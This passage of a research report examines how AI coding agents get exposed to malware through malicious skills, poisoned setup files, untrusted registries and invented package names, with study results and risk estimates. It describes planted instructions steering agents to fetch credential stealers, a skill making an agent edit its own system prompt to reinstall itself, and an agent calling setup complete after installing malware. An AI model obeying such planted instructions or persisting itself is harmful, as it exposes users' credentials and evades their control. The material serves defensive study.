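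The main skill files described real tasks. The malicious command was in a separate setup guide, which the agent was meant to open only when it needed to install or start Paperclip. The guide told the agent to download a program from the attacker's server, run it and delete it. It said the attacker's copy was the only supported way to install Paperclip and warned against the genuine npm package. The downloaded program searched more than 100 locations for passwords and access keys.

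The attacker also uploaded two packages to PyPI that month. Researchers spotted browser-use-headless in under two hours on July 13 and paperclip-ai within an hour on July 20. The volunteer Kamil Mankowski reported both, the first alongside Amazon Inspector. These times measure only how quickly the packages were reported, and Zenity's timeline gives no removal dates. Both packages had downloads until July 26.

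The same person spread similar malware through PyPI and a skill store in the same month, which is about as close to a controlled comparison of the two as real attacks are likely to provide. But the PyPI packages contained the credential-stealing code, while the skills contained only a command to fetch it. Some of the difference may come from how easy each was to recognize rather than how closely people watch each store.

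### What 1.7 million installs means

By August 2, the install counters for this family of skills added up to more than 1.7 million. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* refers to these installs as downloads in its headline. Zenity Labs warns that the counters don't measure unique users and that adding up related skills inflates the total, so we can't tell from it how many people were affected.

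On July 11, the leading skill showed 7,800 installs and six skills together showed 46,600, or almost 7,800 each, so people were probably installing all six at once. Several individual counters later approached 300,000, so around 300,000 installations of the whole set might be a better estimate than the sum of the counters. Even that could include repeat installs by the same users and automated systems.

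Some of the installs came before July 11, while the skills were still harmless. Even after that date, an agent that never opened the setup guide would not have seen the malicious command. But the install counts were high enough to put the skills on the store's trending list, where more people and agents could find them.

Zenity (2026) reports a longer case, in which another malicious skill went undetected for several months, reached more than 250,000 installs and became one of the 150 most popular in a large skill store.

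### The missing removal times

No study appears to have published removal times for a sample of malicious skills. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *OpenClaw Ecosystem Security Report* that their data on takedown delays for individual skills is incomplete.

Their report gives a median of 57 minutes for skills to go from harmless to risky, which is not a removal time. The researchers reconstructed the version histories of 18,682 ClawHub skills up to March 18, 2026, and used existing security assessments to decide which versions were risky. About 48% of the skills were risky from the start, so the label clearly covers much more than malware. Only 35 began with a harmless version and became risky later, and the median describes only those. The Paperclip attacker waited six days after the skills first appeared on skills.sh.

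Zhao and colleagues come closest to measuring removal. They scanned 66,157 skills from a ClawHub snapshot dated April 20, 2026, ran the suspicious ones in a test environment and reviewed the results by hand, confirming 627 as malicious. When the researchers checked ClawHub's records on July 15, only 23 of the 627 were still identifiable, all labeled malicious or suspicious.

These are two observations 86 days apart, so they don't show when the other 604 disappeared or how long they had been available before April. Two publishers account for 88% of the 627 skills, so a couple of decisions by ClawHub could explain most of the result.

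The larger of the two, hightower6eu, had 354 skills in the April snapshot. OpenSourceMalware's *malicious clawhub skills target openclaw users* had already reported 353 malicious skills from this publisher in February. ClawHub may have left nearly all of them up for more than two months after that. Alternatively, Zhao and colleagues may have worked from a copy that still contained removed skills, although they describe the snapshot as publicly available skills. OpenSourceMalware's *malicious clawhub skills use external websites to hide in plain sight* explains that ClawHub's official backup on GitHub kept removed skills.

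*Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) confirmed 157 malicious skills in a collection of 98,380, and the stores removed all 157 after being told. Snyk (2026) identified a malicious skill called clawhub on February 2, and it was gone from the store on February 3. Later that day, a Snyk engineer found a renamed copy from the same attacker, clawdhub1, still available.

To get better figures, researchers will need to save regular copies of the stores. Xiong and Zhang lost access to two of their sources, the GitHub backup and the text of user comments, during their study.

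### Steering an agent's choice of packages

A skill can also lead an agent to malware in an ordinary registry. In *Trust Me, Import This*, Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested this in May. They edited the wording of a harmless skill to make a coding model more likely to use a chosen package that an attacker might control, then gave the model ordinary programming requests. The success rate was the share of requests for which the chosen package appeared in the model's imports, installation commands or dependency list.

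Simply recommending the package often had moderate success, but the recommendation was easy to spot. The researchers then searched automatically for effective wording that still sounded like normal development advice. This achieved high success rates, and the edited skills also worked on other models and kinds of task. The skill scanners and language-model reviewers tested had difficulty detecting them.

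The experiment measured what the models wrote, not whether an agent installed anything. The models included Llama 3.1, Phi-4-mini and Qwen2.5-Coder, which are much weaker than the models behind leading coding agents in late 2026. Newer models might be less likely to accept an unfamiliar package, or they might follow a skill's advice more reliably.

The Paperclip attacker used a cruder version of the idea, a skill with instructions to install browser-use-headless from PyPI. Removing the package quickly can defeat such a skill even if the skill stays up. But a skill can send agents to any site, and the Paperclip skills also sent them to downloads on GitHub, which PyPI can't remove.

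### Scanning, reporting and recall

Scanning is more visible in skill stores than on npm and PyPI. ClawHub lists results from a language-model scanner, a code scanner and VirusTotal. skills.sh uses products from Gen, Socket and Snyk, according to *MalSkills* (2026). Even so, *MalSkills* found 262 previously unreported malicious skills in these two stores and a third that also advertises security checks.

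ClawHub's three scanners, a language-model scanner, VirusTotal and a code scanner, often disagree. Xiong and Zhang found conflicting results for 23,702 of the 61,990 skills that all three had assessed. Two reviewers then judged 180 skills without seeing the scan results. Of the skills they thought needed a closer look, the language-model scanner had flagged an estimated 61%, VirusTotal 25% and the code scanner 22%. Skills that need a closer look are not necessarily malware. The sample was also drawn from only 276 skills whose files the researchers could match exactly to an archive, so the percentages may not hold for the whole store.

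False alarms are as much of a problem here as on PyPI. In a test set where half the skills were malicious, about 80% of the alarms from Zhao and colleagues' detector were correct. On the real ClawHub snapshot, the detector raised 2,473 alarms, of which the team confirmed 627, or about 25%.

Badlani and Bansal argue that agent stores lack the protections npm added over 15 years, such as two-factor login for publishers and provenance. These protections mainly make it harder to hijack someone else's package. The Paperclip attacker published from an account they had created, so the protections would have done little to stop the attack.

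Less is known about how well reporting works in skill stores than on PyPI, which has a report button and trusted reporters. Only 1.7% of ClawHub skills had any comments in June 2026, and by then the store no longer displayed what the comments said. Stores have acted quickly when security companies contacted them, though. Vercel responded within 12 hours, which is similar to PyPI's usual speed. As on PyPI and in the browser stores, most of the known delay in the Paperclip case came before anyone reported the malware. Skill stores may have fewer people searching them for malware.

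Taking down a malicious skill, like taking down an npm or PyPI package, doesn't delete the copies already on users' machines. TechRadar notes that users have to remove the skills themselves. Copies also spread through other repositories. Many people had cloned ClawHub's GitHub backup, and its later disappearance didn't delete the removed skills from their clones.

Deleting the skill's folder may not remove it permanently. Zenity describes one skill that tells the agent to edit its own system prompt, the standing instructions it reads at the start of each session, so that the agent will reinstall the skill if someone deletes it.

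## What coding agents install when no one checks

Like a malicious skill, the setup instructions of an ordinary software project can steer an agent toward the wrong package. In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, Bagmar and Saraf (2026) planted attacks in such projects, mostly in setup files like the README, and recorded what coding agents then installed.

### The setup test

In each run, an agent received a small Python project with working code and the same request to read the project's files, install all the dependencies in a fresh environment, and load the main module to check the result. The request didn't mention security. The projects covered twelve scenarios. Some gave a dependency's name slightly wrong. Others gave the right name but sent the package manager to a registry that an attacker could control. The rest listed versions with known security flaws, used a build file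 that changed the package manager's settings, or produced an error message recommending an unrelated package.

A coding agent combines a model with a harness, the program that runs the model's commands and manages its permissions. Bagmar and Saraf tested nine pairings in June 2026. They ran Claude Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code, Opus and Sonnet again in GitHub's Copilot CLI, and three OpenAI models (GPT-5.5, GPT-5.3-codex and GPT-5.4-mini) in Codex CLI. The ninth pairing used Cursor, which picks a model for each request. They ran most scenarios ten times per pairing, but ran the four with a single wrong name and the one with flawed versions 30 times, using ten different packages.

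An agent counted as catching an attack only if it avoided or flagged the bad package before installing anything. A warning afterwards counted as a failure, because malicious code could already have run. This rule affects the results because, in the four scenarios with a single wrong name, agents tried to install that name in 91 of 1,080 runs and flagged the problem afterwards in 68 of those. Nobody had registered the wrong names, so these installs would have failed, and the resulting errors, which an attacker's package would not have produced, may have prompted some of the warnings.

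### Wrong names and wrong sources

The table adds up the results for all nine pairings.

| What was wrong | Runs caught | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious misspelling in the README | 268 of 270 | 99% |
| Misspelling in the project's dependency file | 270 of 270 | 100% |
| Plausible variant, such as a missing hyphen | 217 of 270 | 80% |
| Misspelling with a reassuring explanation | 234 of 270 | 87% |
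| Two files that disagreed about a name | 90 of 90 | 100% |
| 377 misspelled names in one list | 44 of 90 | 49% |
| Extra registry with a fake newer version of a public package | 55 of 90 | 61% |
| Untrusted registry on the same computer | 17 of 90 | 19% |
| Untrusted registry at an outside web address | 30 of 90 | 33% |
| Extra registry mentioned only inside the dependency list | 25 of 90 | 28% |
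| Build file that redirected the package manager | 30 of 90 | 33% |
| Versions with known flaws | 0 of 270 | 0% |
| Error message recommending an unrelated package | 90 of 90 | 100% |

Agents were much better at spotting wrong names than wrong sources. GPT-5.5 caught 119 of 120 single wrong names but only 1 of 40 untrusted registries. Bagmar and Saraf suspect that the training data explains this, because security advisories often discuss misspelled packages, while many companies use an extra registry for legitimate reasons. They didn't test that explanation.

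Results varied widely around the averages, depending on the pairing of model and harness. Cursor installed the plausible variants in 28 of 30 runs, while Opus never did in either harness. In Claude Code, Opus caught everything except the flawed versions. Haiku, the cheapest of the three Claude models, did slightly better than Sonnet on the plausible variants, so a more capable model isn't always safer.

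The scenario with the fake newer version exploits how pip chooses between registries. The project needs a private package that only the extra registry offers, so the agent has a good reason to use that registry. But pip then looks for every other package in both places and takes the highest version it finds. The attacker's registry offers a fake copy of a well-known testing library, numbered higher than any real release, so pip installs the fake. All the Claude pairings avoided this every time, while Cursor and the three Codex pairings mostly installed the fake. Some of the successes may have been accidental, because models that installed the private package separately were trying to avoid version conflicts, not attacks.

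Opus avoided the registry on the same computer because it downloaded the package without installing it, unpacked it and found code that collected passwords and access keys. In a failed run, Sonnet reported that setup was complete and mentioned the registry as if it were an ordinary detail.

The agents were more suspicious of instructions in error messages than of those in the project's own files. Every pairing refused to install a package when an error message instructed it to, and the agents often pointed out that none of the project's files mentioned the package. Yet most used an unknown registry when the project's files specified it. An attacker who can edit those files therefore doesn't need a convincing package name.

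The same weakness appeared in smaller tests on npm and Cargo, Rust's package manager. Sonnet and GPT-5.5 installed from untrusted registries without comment. The npm test with an outside address was the only one in which Opus refused before any code ran.

These percentages depend on the examples chosen, especially for the registries, where each scenario used a single setup. The test also leaves out hijacked releases, which have the right name and come from the right registry.

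### The same model in a different harness

Bagmar and Saraf found that Opus caught the attack using a registry on the same computer in all 10 runs in Claude Code, but in only 9 of 30 runs in Copilot CLI with identical files. If the harness made no difference, a gap this large would occur in about one in 9,000 such tests.

Bagmar and Saraf attribute the difference between Claude Code and Copilot CLI to an approval step. Claude Code normally shows the user a command and waits for approval, whereas they ran Copilot CLI with approvals turned off. But every run was non-interactive, so nobody was there to approve anything. Sonnet and Haiku also ran in Claude Code, and together they caught this attack in only 3 of 20 runs. The comparison shows that the harness matters, but not which part of it is responsible.

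The result reversed when the untrusted registry was at an outside web address. Sonnet caught it in none of its 10 runs in Claude Code and in all 10 in Copilot CLI. Bagmar and Saraf attribute this to security advice in Copilot CLI's standing instructions. The address belonged to a service for temporary public links, which may have made it look suspicious, and an attacker with a more ordinary address might succeed more often. Sonnet again did better in Claude Code on the build file attack, catching it every time there and never in Copilot CLI.

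A company therefore can't tell from the model's name alone how safely an agent installs software. A test of one pairing of model and harness is weak evidence about another, and an update to the harness could change the result even if the model stays the same.

### Security instructions and an automatic check

Asking coding agents to be careful helps, but mainly with the dangers mentioned in the request. Bagmar and Saraf gave the Codex models increasingly detailed instructions and tested whether they caught the registry that appeared only inside the dependency list. The models caught it in none of 15 runs without an instruction, in 33% with a general request to be careful, in 87% when told to verify names and sources, and in 93% when told to flag any registry other than PyPI. The same models had caught 9 of 30 such attacks in the main test without any instruction, so the improvement is probably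 smaller than these figures suggest.

None of these instructions stopped the models from installing a version with known flaws, although one model remarked that the version was quite old. When a different instruction told Sonnet to check versions against known flaws, its score rose from 2 of 10 to 10 of 10, so it evidently had the knowledge but didn't use it during an ordinary setup.

In another test, Sonnet installed malware from the untrusted registry in all ten runs. When asked afterwards for a quick security review, it found the malware every time. After such a review, the user can replace any exposed keys, but the malware may already have sent them out.

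Bagmar and Saraf also built an automatic check that doesn't depend on the model's judgment. It is a program of about 400 lines that Claude Code runs before each command. When the command is a pip install, the program looks for:

- names very close to those of popular packages
- packages that PyPI doesn't have, or that first appeared less than 30 days ago
- registries other than PyPI, including ones mentioned only in a dependency list or set through a configuration file
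- versions with known flaws for which a fix exists

If the tool finds a problem, it blocks the command and tells the agent why. It caught ten of the eleven scenarios it was tested on. It missed the one in which an error message recommended a package, because that package exists on PyPI. Every agent had caught that attack without the tool. The name and source checks wrongly flagged five of the 1,000 most-downloaded PyPI packages.

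The check's creators designed it for these scenarios, so its catch rate is a poor guide to how well it would catch new attacks. It also covers only `pip install` commands, so it would miss `uv sync`, which can install packages that PyPI has already deleted.

The check would probably have stopped fabrice, whose name differs from fabric by one letter. It would probably have let through the hijacked LiteLLM versions, because the package had the right name, came from PyPI and was well over 30 days old, and databases had no entry for the malicious versions when they appeared. The age rule is based on when the package first appeared, whereas a waiting period is based on the age of the version.

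### Names that nobody has registered

Agents sometimes try to install packages that don't exist. An attacker who knows which name a model tends to invent can register it and wait for an agent to install it, a practice known as slopsquatting. *Nearly one in five packages an AI names do not exist* (Churchill, 2026) cites a study presented at a USENIX conference, in which 19.7% of the packages that models named did not exist. The models often repeated the same invented names, which makes the attack practical.

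Today's agents may do this less often. Bagmar and Saraf ran a control in which a project used the library Celery but the project's documentation never named the package to install. All seven models identified the right name in every run. An obscure library would be a harder test, because Celery is well known and its package has the same name as the library.

A similar danger comes from documentation written for agents. Some websites publish a file called llms.txt, which summarizes the site for language models and often includes installation instructions. Jeremy Howard proposed the format in September 2024, and Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) covers 584,107 such files. If a company renames a package or mistypes its name, agents following the company's llms.txt may try to install a package whose name anyone can register.

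In August 2026, researchers reported searching 6,214 websites of defense contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms, according to TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code*. On 120 of these sites, they found a file that named at least one unregistered package or web domain. They registered some of the names and uploaded harmless packages that notified them when installed.

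The first message from an install at a Fortune 500 company arrived in under an hour, and a few dozen more installs followed. The packages also recorded which program had started each install, which is better evidence than a download count. Heaton (2026), in *Your supplier's docs now tell your AI what to install*, reports that these programs were the coding agents Claude, Codex and Nous Research's Hermes.

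Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* attributes the work to a team at Pandex. It reports 8,565 files and 237 outdated or wrong references, while TechRadar reports 8,265 files and Heaton reports 227 install commands. Tom's Hardware also reports that the first install came after four minutes, which is consistent with the other accounts if the Fortune 500 company wasn't the first to install a package.

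Four minutes is shorter than the fastest first alert for the hijacked releases of well-known packages, which took at least 20 minutes. If an attacker registers an unclaimed name that agents already look for, the first victim may therefore install the package before anyone could realistically take it down.

The number of agents at risk is hard to estimate. Ahrefs, which sells tools for analyzing web traffic, found that 97% of the llms.txt files in its sample had no visitors in May 2026. An error would do harm mainly in the few files that agents do read, which probably include the documentation of popular products.

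Tom's Hardware reports that the team found one name that someone had already used for real malware. But attacks can be hard to tell from experiments. OSV's *MAL-2026-11069* (2026) describes clerk-next-fix-auth-protection, an npm package whose name suggests a login tool for web applications. It contained no working code, but its two install scripts sent the user's name, the computer's name and the current folder to an outside server. By default, npm 12 would have blocked both scripts. The record lists the package as malicious but doesn't identify the publisher, and a researcher's test package could look much the same.

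### Old versions and new ones

A model that recalls a version number from its training data will often choose an old one. This can protect the user from a malicious release published that morning. Software whose requirements allow new releases lacks this protection. Writing about the LiteLLM attack, Willison cites a count of 2,337 packages that depended on the library, 88% of which had no version limit that would have kept the malicious releases out.

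The disadvantage of old versions is that people have had time to find flaws in them. Bagmar and Saraf cite an analysis of 117,062 dependency changes in which agents chose versions with known flaws in 2.46% of cases and people in 1.64%.

Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, measured how often agents choose old versions, using 60 programming tasks, ten for each of six software ecosystems. A typical task asked for a Python project that does heavy matrix calculations, without naming a package. Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in OpenCode each did every task three times. The researchers left out runs in which the agent didn't use the expected package. They called a choice outdated if it ruled out the newest release.

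| Ecosystem | Outdated choices, Opus 5.5 | Outdated choices, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions (automated builds) | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Maven (Java) | 6 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Cargo (Rust) | 3 of 26 | 2 of 25 |
| Go | 3 of 30 | 3 of 23 |
| PyPI | 0 of 21 | 0 of 23 |
| npm | 0 of 9 | 0 of 8 |
| All | 42 of 146 (29%) | 54 of 139 (39%) |

GitHub Actions accounts for more than half of the outdated choices. Excluding it, the rates fall to 10% for Opus and 22% for DeepSeek. Neither agent made an outdated choice on npm or PyPI, where they mostly used commands that look up the newest release, such as `npm install` and `uv add`, so their memory of old versions hardly mattered.

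Outdated knowledge therefore does not reliably protect an agent from a newly hijacked release when it adds a package from npm or PyPI. The npm result comes from only 17 runs, but it fits how the commands work.

In GitHub Actions, which has no such command, both agents wrote version labels from memory. One label was v4 of a common build step, whose newest release was v7.0.1. Even these old labels offer limited protection, because the publisher, or an attacker who gained control of the project, could move v4 to newer code.

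Maven shows how much a lookup helps. Opus checked the main Java registry in 24 of 30 runs, while DeepSeek did so in only 14. But a lookup doesn't guarantee a current version. DeepSeek twice used a search service whose index was out of date. In another run it saw that the newest release of a database library was 26.7.0 but chose 9.7.0 "for predictability". Both agents also chose some older versions to stay compatible with other software.

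When an agent tries to add a dependency, YUL, the tool the paper is named after, looks up the newest release in the registry. If the agent's choice excludes that release or the package doesn't exist, YUL rejects the change and shows the agent what to correct. With YUL installed, Opus ended up with the newest release in 39 of the 42 runs where it had first made an outdated choice, and DeepSeek did in 52 of 54.

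YUL reduces the risk from known flaws but increases exposure to new malware. During the axios attack, it would have rejected a request that specified the previous, harmless version and recommended the malicious one, because npm listed that as the newest. Sharma and colleagues note that waiting periods keep software on outdated versions for longer. They designed YUL to keep software up to date, so a user who wants protection from both known flaws and new malware would have to change what YUL recommends.

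Whether malware or a known flaw in an outdated package is the greater risk depends on what happens to the code. Malware can run during the install and steal any keys in the sandbox. A known flaw does harm only if someone exploits it, which is unlikely in a sandbox that exists for an hour. But if the agent's code goes into a public website, the outdated package may stay there for years, long enough for attackers to find it.

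### What human review contributed

Bagmar and Saraf had no human comparison group, so they did not test whether a person would have caught the problem, as people who warn about unsupervised agents often assume. They claim only that a developer may notice an odd name or address before pressing enter, and the evidence they cite suggests that developers often don't. A 2016 thesis recorded 45,334 installs of look-alike packages in two weeks across the registries for Python, JavaScript and Ruby.

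People also leave wrong package names in place for a long time. PyPI's placeholder package sklearn, which warns users that they probably want scikit-learn, still had about 1.77 million downloads in a month, though many of these probably came from automated systems repeating the same mistake. The misspelling tdqm, for the popular library tqdm, appears in more than 960 public dependency lists. Agents may well be more careful with obvious misspellings than the people they replace.

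Untrusted registries are harder to judge. A developer who reads the whole command could notice an unfamiliar address. But Bagmar and Saraf found the option for adding a registry in more than 5,500 README files, so a developer may see that option as routine. If the address is in a dependency list, the install command doesn't show it.

Developers who do check a package mostly look at its reputation rather than its code, according to research that Bagmar and Saraf cite. A reputation check can be enough to catch a malicious package with a newly invented name. Churchill describes an engineer at the software firm Softjourn whose agent recommended an unfamiliar package. The company requires staff to check such recommendations by hand. The engineer didn't install the package because its source repository was a few days old and had almost no downloads. An attacker had registered the name and filled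 the package with malware.

This is one anecdote, but it shows what a quick check can achieve. A program can make the same check, and Bagmar and Saraf's program already looks at a package's age. The package fabrice was years old by then, so it would have been harder to reject by age.

Checking a package's reputation helps even less against hijacked releases, because attackers target packages that have a good reputation. A developer who looked up LiteLLM during the attack would have found a popular library with a long history. They would have had to read the new release's code to find the malware.

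## How exposed an installing agent is

An agent's chance of installing malware depends on how long malicious versions stay available, how often the agent installs software, and which packages it picks. Researchers have measured only the first of these well, though their figures for it cover different intervals.

| Case | Interval timed | Sample | Typical duration | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
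| Malware on npm, PyPI and RubyGems (Ohm and colleagues) | Publication to public report | 174 packages, 2015–2019 | Mean 209 days, median 67 days | Copies of long-lived packages were easier to recover |
| fabrice on PyPI | Publication to removal | One package | Over 1,300 days | Famous because it is extreme |
| Malware reports to PyPI in 2025 | Report to handling | Over 2,000 reports | 92% within 24 hours | Leaves out the time before the report |
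| Hijacked releases (Santos-Grueiro) | Publication to removal | 41 releases from 12 attacks | Median 3.1 hours | Favors closely watched packages |
| Chrome malware (Hsu and colleagues) | Last update to removal | 10,426 extensions | Mean 380 days | One developer supplied a tenth of the sample |
| Chrome malware (Moreno and colleagues) | Latest version to removal | Malware-labeled extensions that resembled others | Median 282 days | Google applied the label inconsistently |
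| Edge copies of Chrome malware (Chaudhry and colleagues) | Removal from Chrome to removal from Edge, or to the study's end | 13 extensions | Mean 480 days | Includes only copies that Microsoft had missed |
| Paperclip skills (Zenity Labs) | Malicious edit to removal | One attack | 22 days | A single case |

An agent that checks only the registry stays exposed until the registry stops offering the malware, so the time from publication to removal matters most. Semgrep's *Your Window of Exposure is the Attacker's Window of Opportunity* (2026) ends the window earlier, when researchers decide whether a package is safe. That endpoint suits a developer who follows security news, but an agent mid-task probably won't learn of the decision.

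### From dwell time to a chance per install

For a single package, the chance that a fresh install at a random moment gets a malicious version is roughly:

attack rate × mean dwell time

Suppose, for illustration, that attackers hijack a package once every ten years and each attack lasts 8.7 hours on average. The package is then malicious for 8.7 of every 87,600 hours, so an agent that installs it at a random time has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so while it is malicious. Several malicious versions published in a row count as one attack, lasting from the first publication to the last removal, because counting them separately would double-count the hours when two were online.

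The 8.7 hours is the mean of ten hypothetical attacks, nine lasting 3 hours and one lasting 60 hours, the longest known case in Santos-Grueiro's sample. A random install could fall in any of the 87 hours they last in total. Using the median of 3 hours would put the chance at about 1 in 29,000, which is almost three times too low because the median doesn't depend on how long the longest attack lasts. If that attack lasted 600 hours instead of 60, the median would still be 3 hours, but the risk would be seven times as high.

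The attack rate is harder to estimate. Santos-Grueiro counted 1,654 attacked npm packages over about three and a half years. npm has 3.57 million packages, so on average each would be attacked about once every 7,500 years. With the same illustrative 8.7 hours, the chance per package would be about 1 in 7.6 million, or 1 in 95,000 for an install that brings in 80 packages.

Those odds probably make the packages that agents use look much safer than they are, because most npm packages are obscure and attackers prefer popular ones. The attacks also come in bursts. The 1,654 packages belong to 33 incidents, about one every five or six weeks, so an agent could install safely for a month and then face dozens of malicious packages in one evening.

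The formula also assumes that every install takes the newest version. For LiteLLM, PyPI estimated that 40% to 50% of installs did, which would roughly halve the average chance per install. In FutureSearch's breakdown by package manager, malicious version 1.82.8 had 23,142 downloads through pip and 8,901 through uv, while downloads of the safe versions leaned toward uv, whose users more often have a lockfile. Nobody seems to have measured what share of agents' installs take the newest version.

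Attacks and installs may also be spread unevenly over the day. The Nx attack ran from 6:32 PM to 10:44 PM Eastern time, and the axios attack from 8:21 PM to 11:15 PM. Most office workers in the eastern United States had stopped work by then, but an agent working through a queue of tasks overnight would have kept installing packages. Two attacks don't establish a pattern, though, and the LiteLLM attack began during the European working day.

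### How often an agent installs

A developer might update a project once a week, while an agent that starts every task in an empty sandbox may make a fresh install many times a day. The table shows how this difference affects exposure to a malicious version that is online for 3.1 hours.

| Fresh installs that include the package | Chance that at least one gets the malware |
|---|---|
| One a week, at a random time | 1.8% |
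| One a day, at a random time | 13% |
| One every four hours | 78% |
| One every hour | 100% |

The weekly figure is 3.1 hours divided by the 168 hours in a week. Installing every hour is certain to bring in the malware because at least three installs fall within the window. If the installs happened at random times but averaged one an hour, the chance would be about 95%.

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents that each do a fresh install every hour, and 5% of the installs include the package. That makes 50 malicious installs an hour, or about 155 in 3.1 hours. If each install is equally likely to include the package, about 147 different agents get the malware, some of them more than once. If the same 50 agents always use the package, only those 50 get the malware, three or four times each.

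Even a low rate of exposure can affect many developers when agents are widely used. Probabl's *Data deep dive #1* cites a figure of 4 million developers using Codex each week in April 2026. If each developer's agent made one fresh install a week, and 5% of those installs included the package, a 3.1-hour attack would reach about 3,700 developers. The install rate and the 5% are again illustrative.

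The agent's own software is another source of fresh installs. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) counts 18.0 releases a week for the harness OpenCode and 12.4 for Codex, against 0.8 for the editor VS Code. A harness that updates itself at that pace runs new code almost every day, regardless of which packages its tasks need.

On October 29, 2026, the extension marketplace for the code editor Cursor offered a tampered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension for about 11 hours, according to *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026). The tampering affected the Windows and macOS builds of versions 2.1.312 and 2.1.313, so updating from the first to the second didn't help. An editor that checked for updates once a day at a random time would have had a 46% chance of checking during those hours. The copies on Anthropic's official channels were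 clean. Arghire reports in *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack* (2026) that the extension gathered information about the computer and tried to open a hidden remote connection to it.

### What is online and what people install

Most hijacked releases disappear within hours, but some new malicious packages last for months. If 90% of malicious packages lasted 3 hours and the other 10% lasted 300 days (7,200 hours), the nine short-lived packages in every ten would be online for a total of 27 hours, and the long-lived one for 7,200. Long-lived packages would therefore make up 99.6% of the malicious packages online at any given moment.

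Download counts reverse this result. The malicious LiteLLM versions had more than 119,000 downloads in 2 hours and 32 minutes, or about 780 a minute. At that rate, they would take roughly 47 minutes to reach 37,100 downloads, the total *CHASE* reports for fabrice over more than three and a half years. The LiteLLM versions had about 40,000 times as many downloads per hour online as fabrice.

In the example with ten packages, suppose only one of the nine short-lived packages is a hijack on the scale of LiteLLM and the rest have as few downloads per hour as fabrice. The hijack would still account for about 94% of malicious downloads, despite being online for only three hours.

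New malicious packages usually reach few machines. The 219 that *Cutting the Gordian Knot* found on PyPI had 39,420 downloads in three months, an average of 180 each. The security company Sophos describes a security test in which Claude uploaded a package to PyPI under a name that a document in the test environment told developers to install. The package was available for about an hour and reached 15 systems, including a security company's scanner.

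An agent that mostly installs well-known libraries is therefore much more likely to encounter a hijacked release than a package like fabrice. But download totals include everyone's installs, even those from automated builds, and an agent that takes package names from unfamiliar repositories or skills may install obscure packages more often than those totals suggest. Bagmar and Saraf found that agents usually reject misspelled names, which lowers the risk from look-alikes but not from obscure packages with plausible, original names.

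Mirrors can keep serving a malicious package after PyPI removes it, so an agent that installs through a mirror can be exposed for longer than PyPI's removal time. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* reports more than 4,500 malicious packages on PyPI mirrors, with over 200,000 downloads.

### Measured installs and documented infections

No published study seems to measure how often agents make fresh installs. The closest evidence comes from pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. In *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026) counted 53,277 dependency changes in 33,596 pull requests written by agents. Of those changes, 45% added a dependency, or about 0.7 additions per pull request.

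By contrast, *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) reports that agents added new dependencies in only 1.3% of pull requests. A few pull requests with very long dependency lists could explain part of the gap between the two studies, which may also define an addition differently. In 75% of the pull requests that added dependencies, the agent also gave a version constraint, though a version range can still let in a new malicious release.

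Neither number measures how often agents install packages, because a pull request shows only the result of a task. The agent may have installed the same dependencies in several sandboxes along the way, or installed a package, run its code and removed it, leaving no trace in the pull request.

Security vendors make broader claims with less evidence. JFrog (2026) reports that npm has overtaken Maven as the most-used package ecosystem by traffic and links this to agents' preference for scripting languages, but gives no figure for agents' share of that traffic. Probabl wanted to test whether agents were driving the growth in scikit-learn downloads, but found no continuous data on how many people use agents.

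Aikido describes react-codeshift, a package name that a language model apparently invented while writing a set of 47 skills. The name spread to 237 repositories before a researcher registered it. The package then had a couple of downloads a day, which Aikido attributes to agents following the skills. Agents may be the cause, but scanners and mirrors also download new packages, and the count doesn't separate downloads by source.

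The test with unregistered names in llms.txt files avoids that problem because it traced the installs to particular agents. *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the few dozen installs included some from startups as well as Fortune 500 companies. But nobody knows how many agents read the same files without installing anything, so the test doesn't give a rate either.

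The clearest documented infection with real malware happened at FutureSearch, where Cursor started a tool server that pulled in the malicious LiteLLM version. FutureSearch points out that the attacker didn't have to trick a language model. The harness started the server automatically, and the model neither chose the package nor was given its name, so a more cautious model would not have prevented the infection.

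FutureSearch's timeline of the infection also supports PyPI's figure of 2 hours and 32 minutes for how long that attack lasted, rather than the 46 minutes in FutureSearch's own download analysis. That analysis puts the quarantine at 11:25 UTC, but the engineer didn't identify the malware until 11:40 and reported it only after that.

Other incidents could have led to an infection, but the reports don't confirm one. On October 22, 2026, the company Forever Security described an instruction file in a Downloads folder that was meant to get Codex to install a malicious package. VPNCentral's *Claude-assisted commit adds PromptMink malware to crypto trading agent* describes a code change, written with Claude's help, that made a malicious npm package a dependency of a trading program. The change shows that malware can get into a project through an agent's work, but it doesn't show who later installed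 the package.

### After the install

A script needs only seconds to read a few key files and send them to an attacker. In the npm malware that Guo and colleagues classified, 4,350 packages sent data out, while only 236 tried to stay on the machine. Most had therefore done their main work by the time the install finished. *From Compromised Package to Cloud Breach* (Trent, 2026) relays a finding by the security company Qualys that install scripts had stolen credentials even where the user canceled the install.

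At FutureSearch, the malicious version arrived at 10:58 and tried to install a lasting component at 11:07. The engineer's forced restart at 11:09 interrupted that attempt and left an empty file. But the malware had already been running for several minutes. PyPI received its first report about an hour after the infection, so even an instant response would have been too late for this machine.

A takedown protects people who have not yet installed the malware. For those who have, the damage continues until they replace the stolen credentials, and it can spread to other projects. JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* traces the LiteLLM attack to a malicious version of the security scanner Trivy. LiteLLM's automated build ran that version, which stole credentials that the attackers later used to publish the malicious releases. According to HackerNoon, the attackers compromised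 Trivy on March 19, 2026, and used the stolen token on March 24. Replacing the token between those dates could have prevented the second attack, even though removing the bad Trivy version could not.

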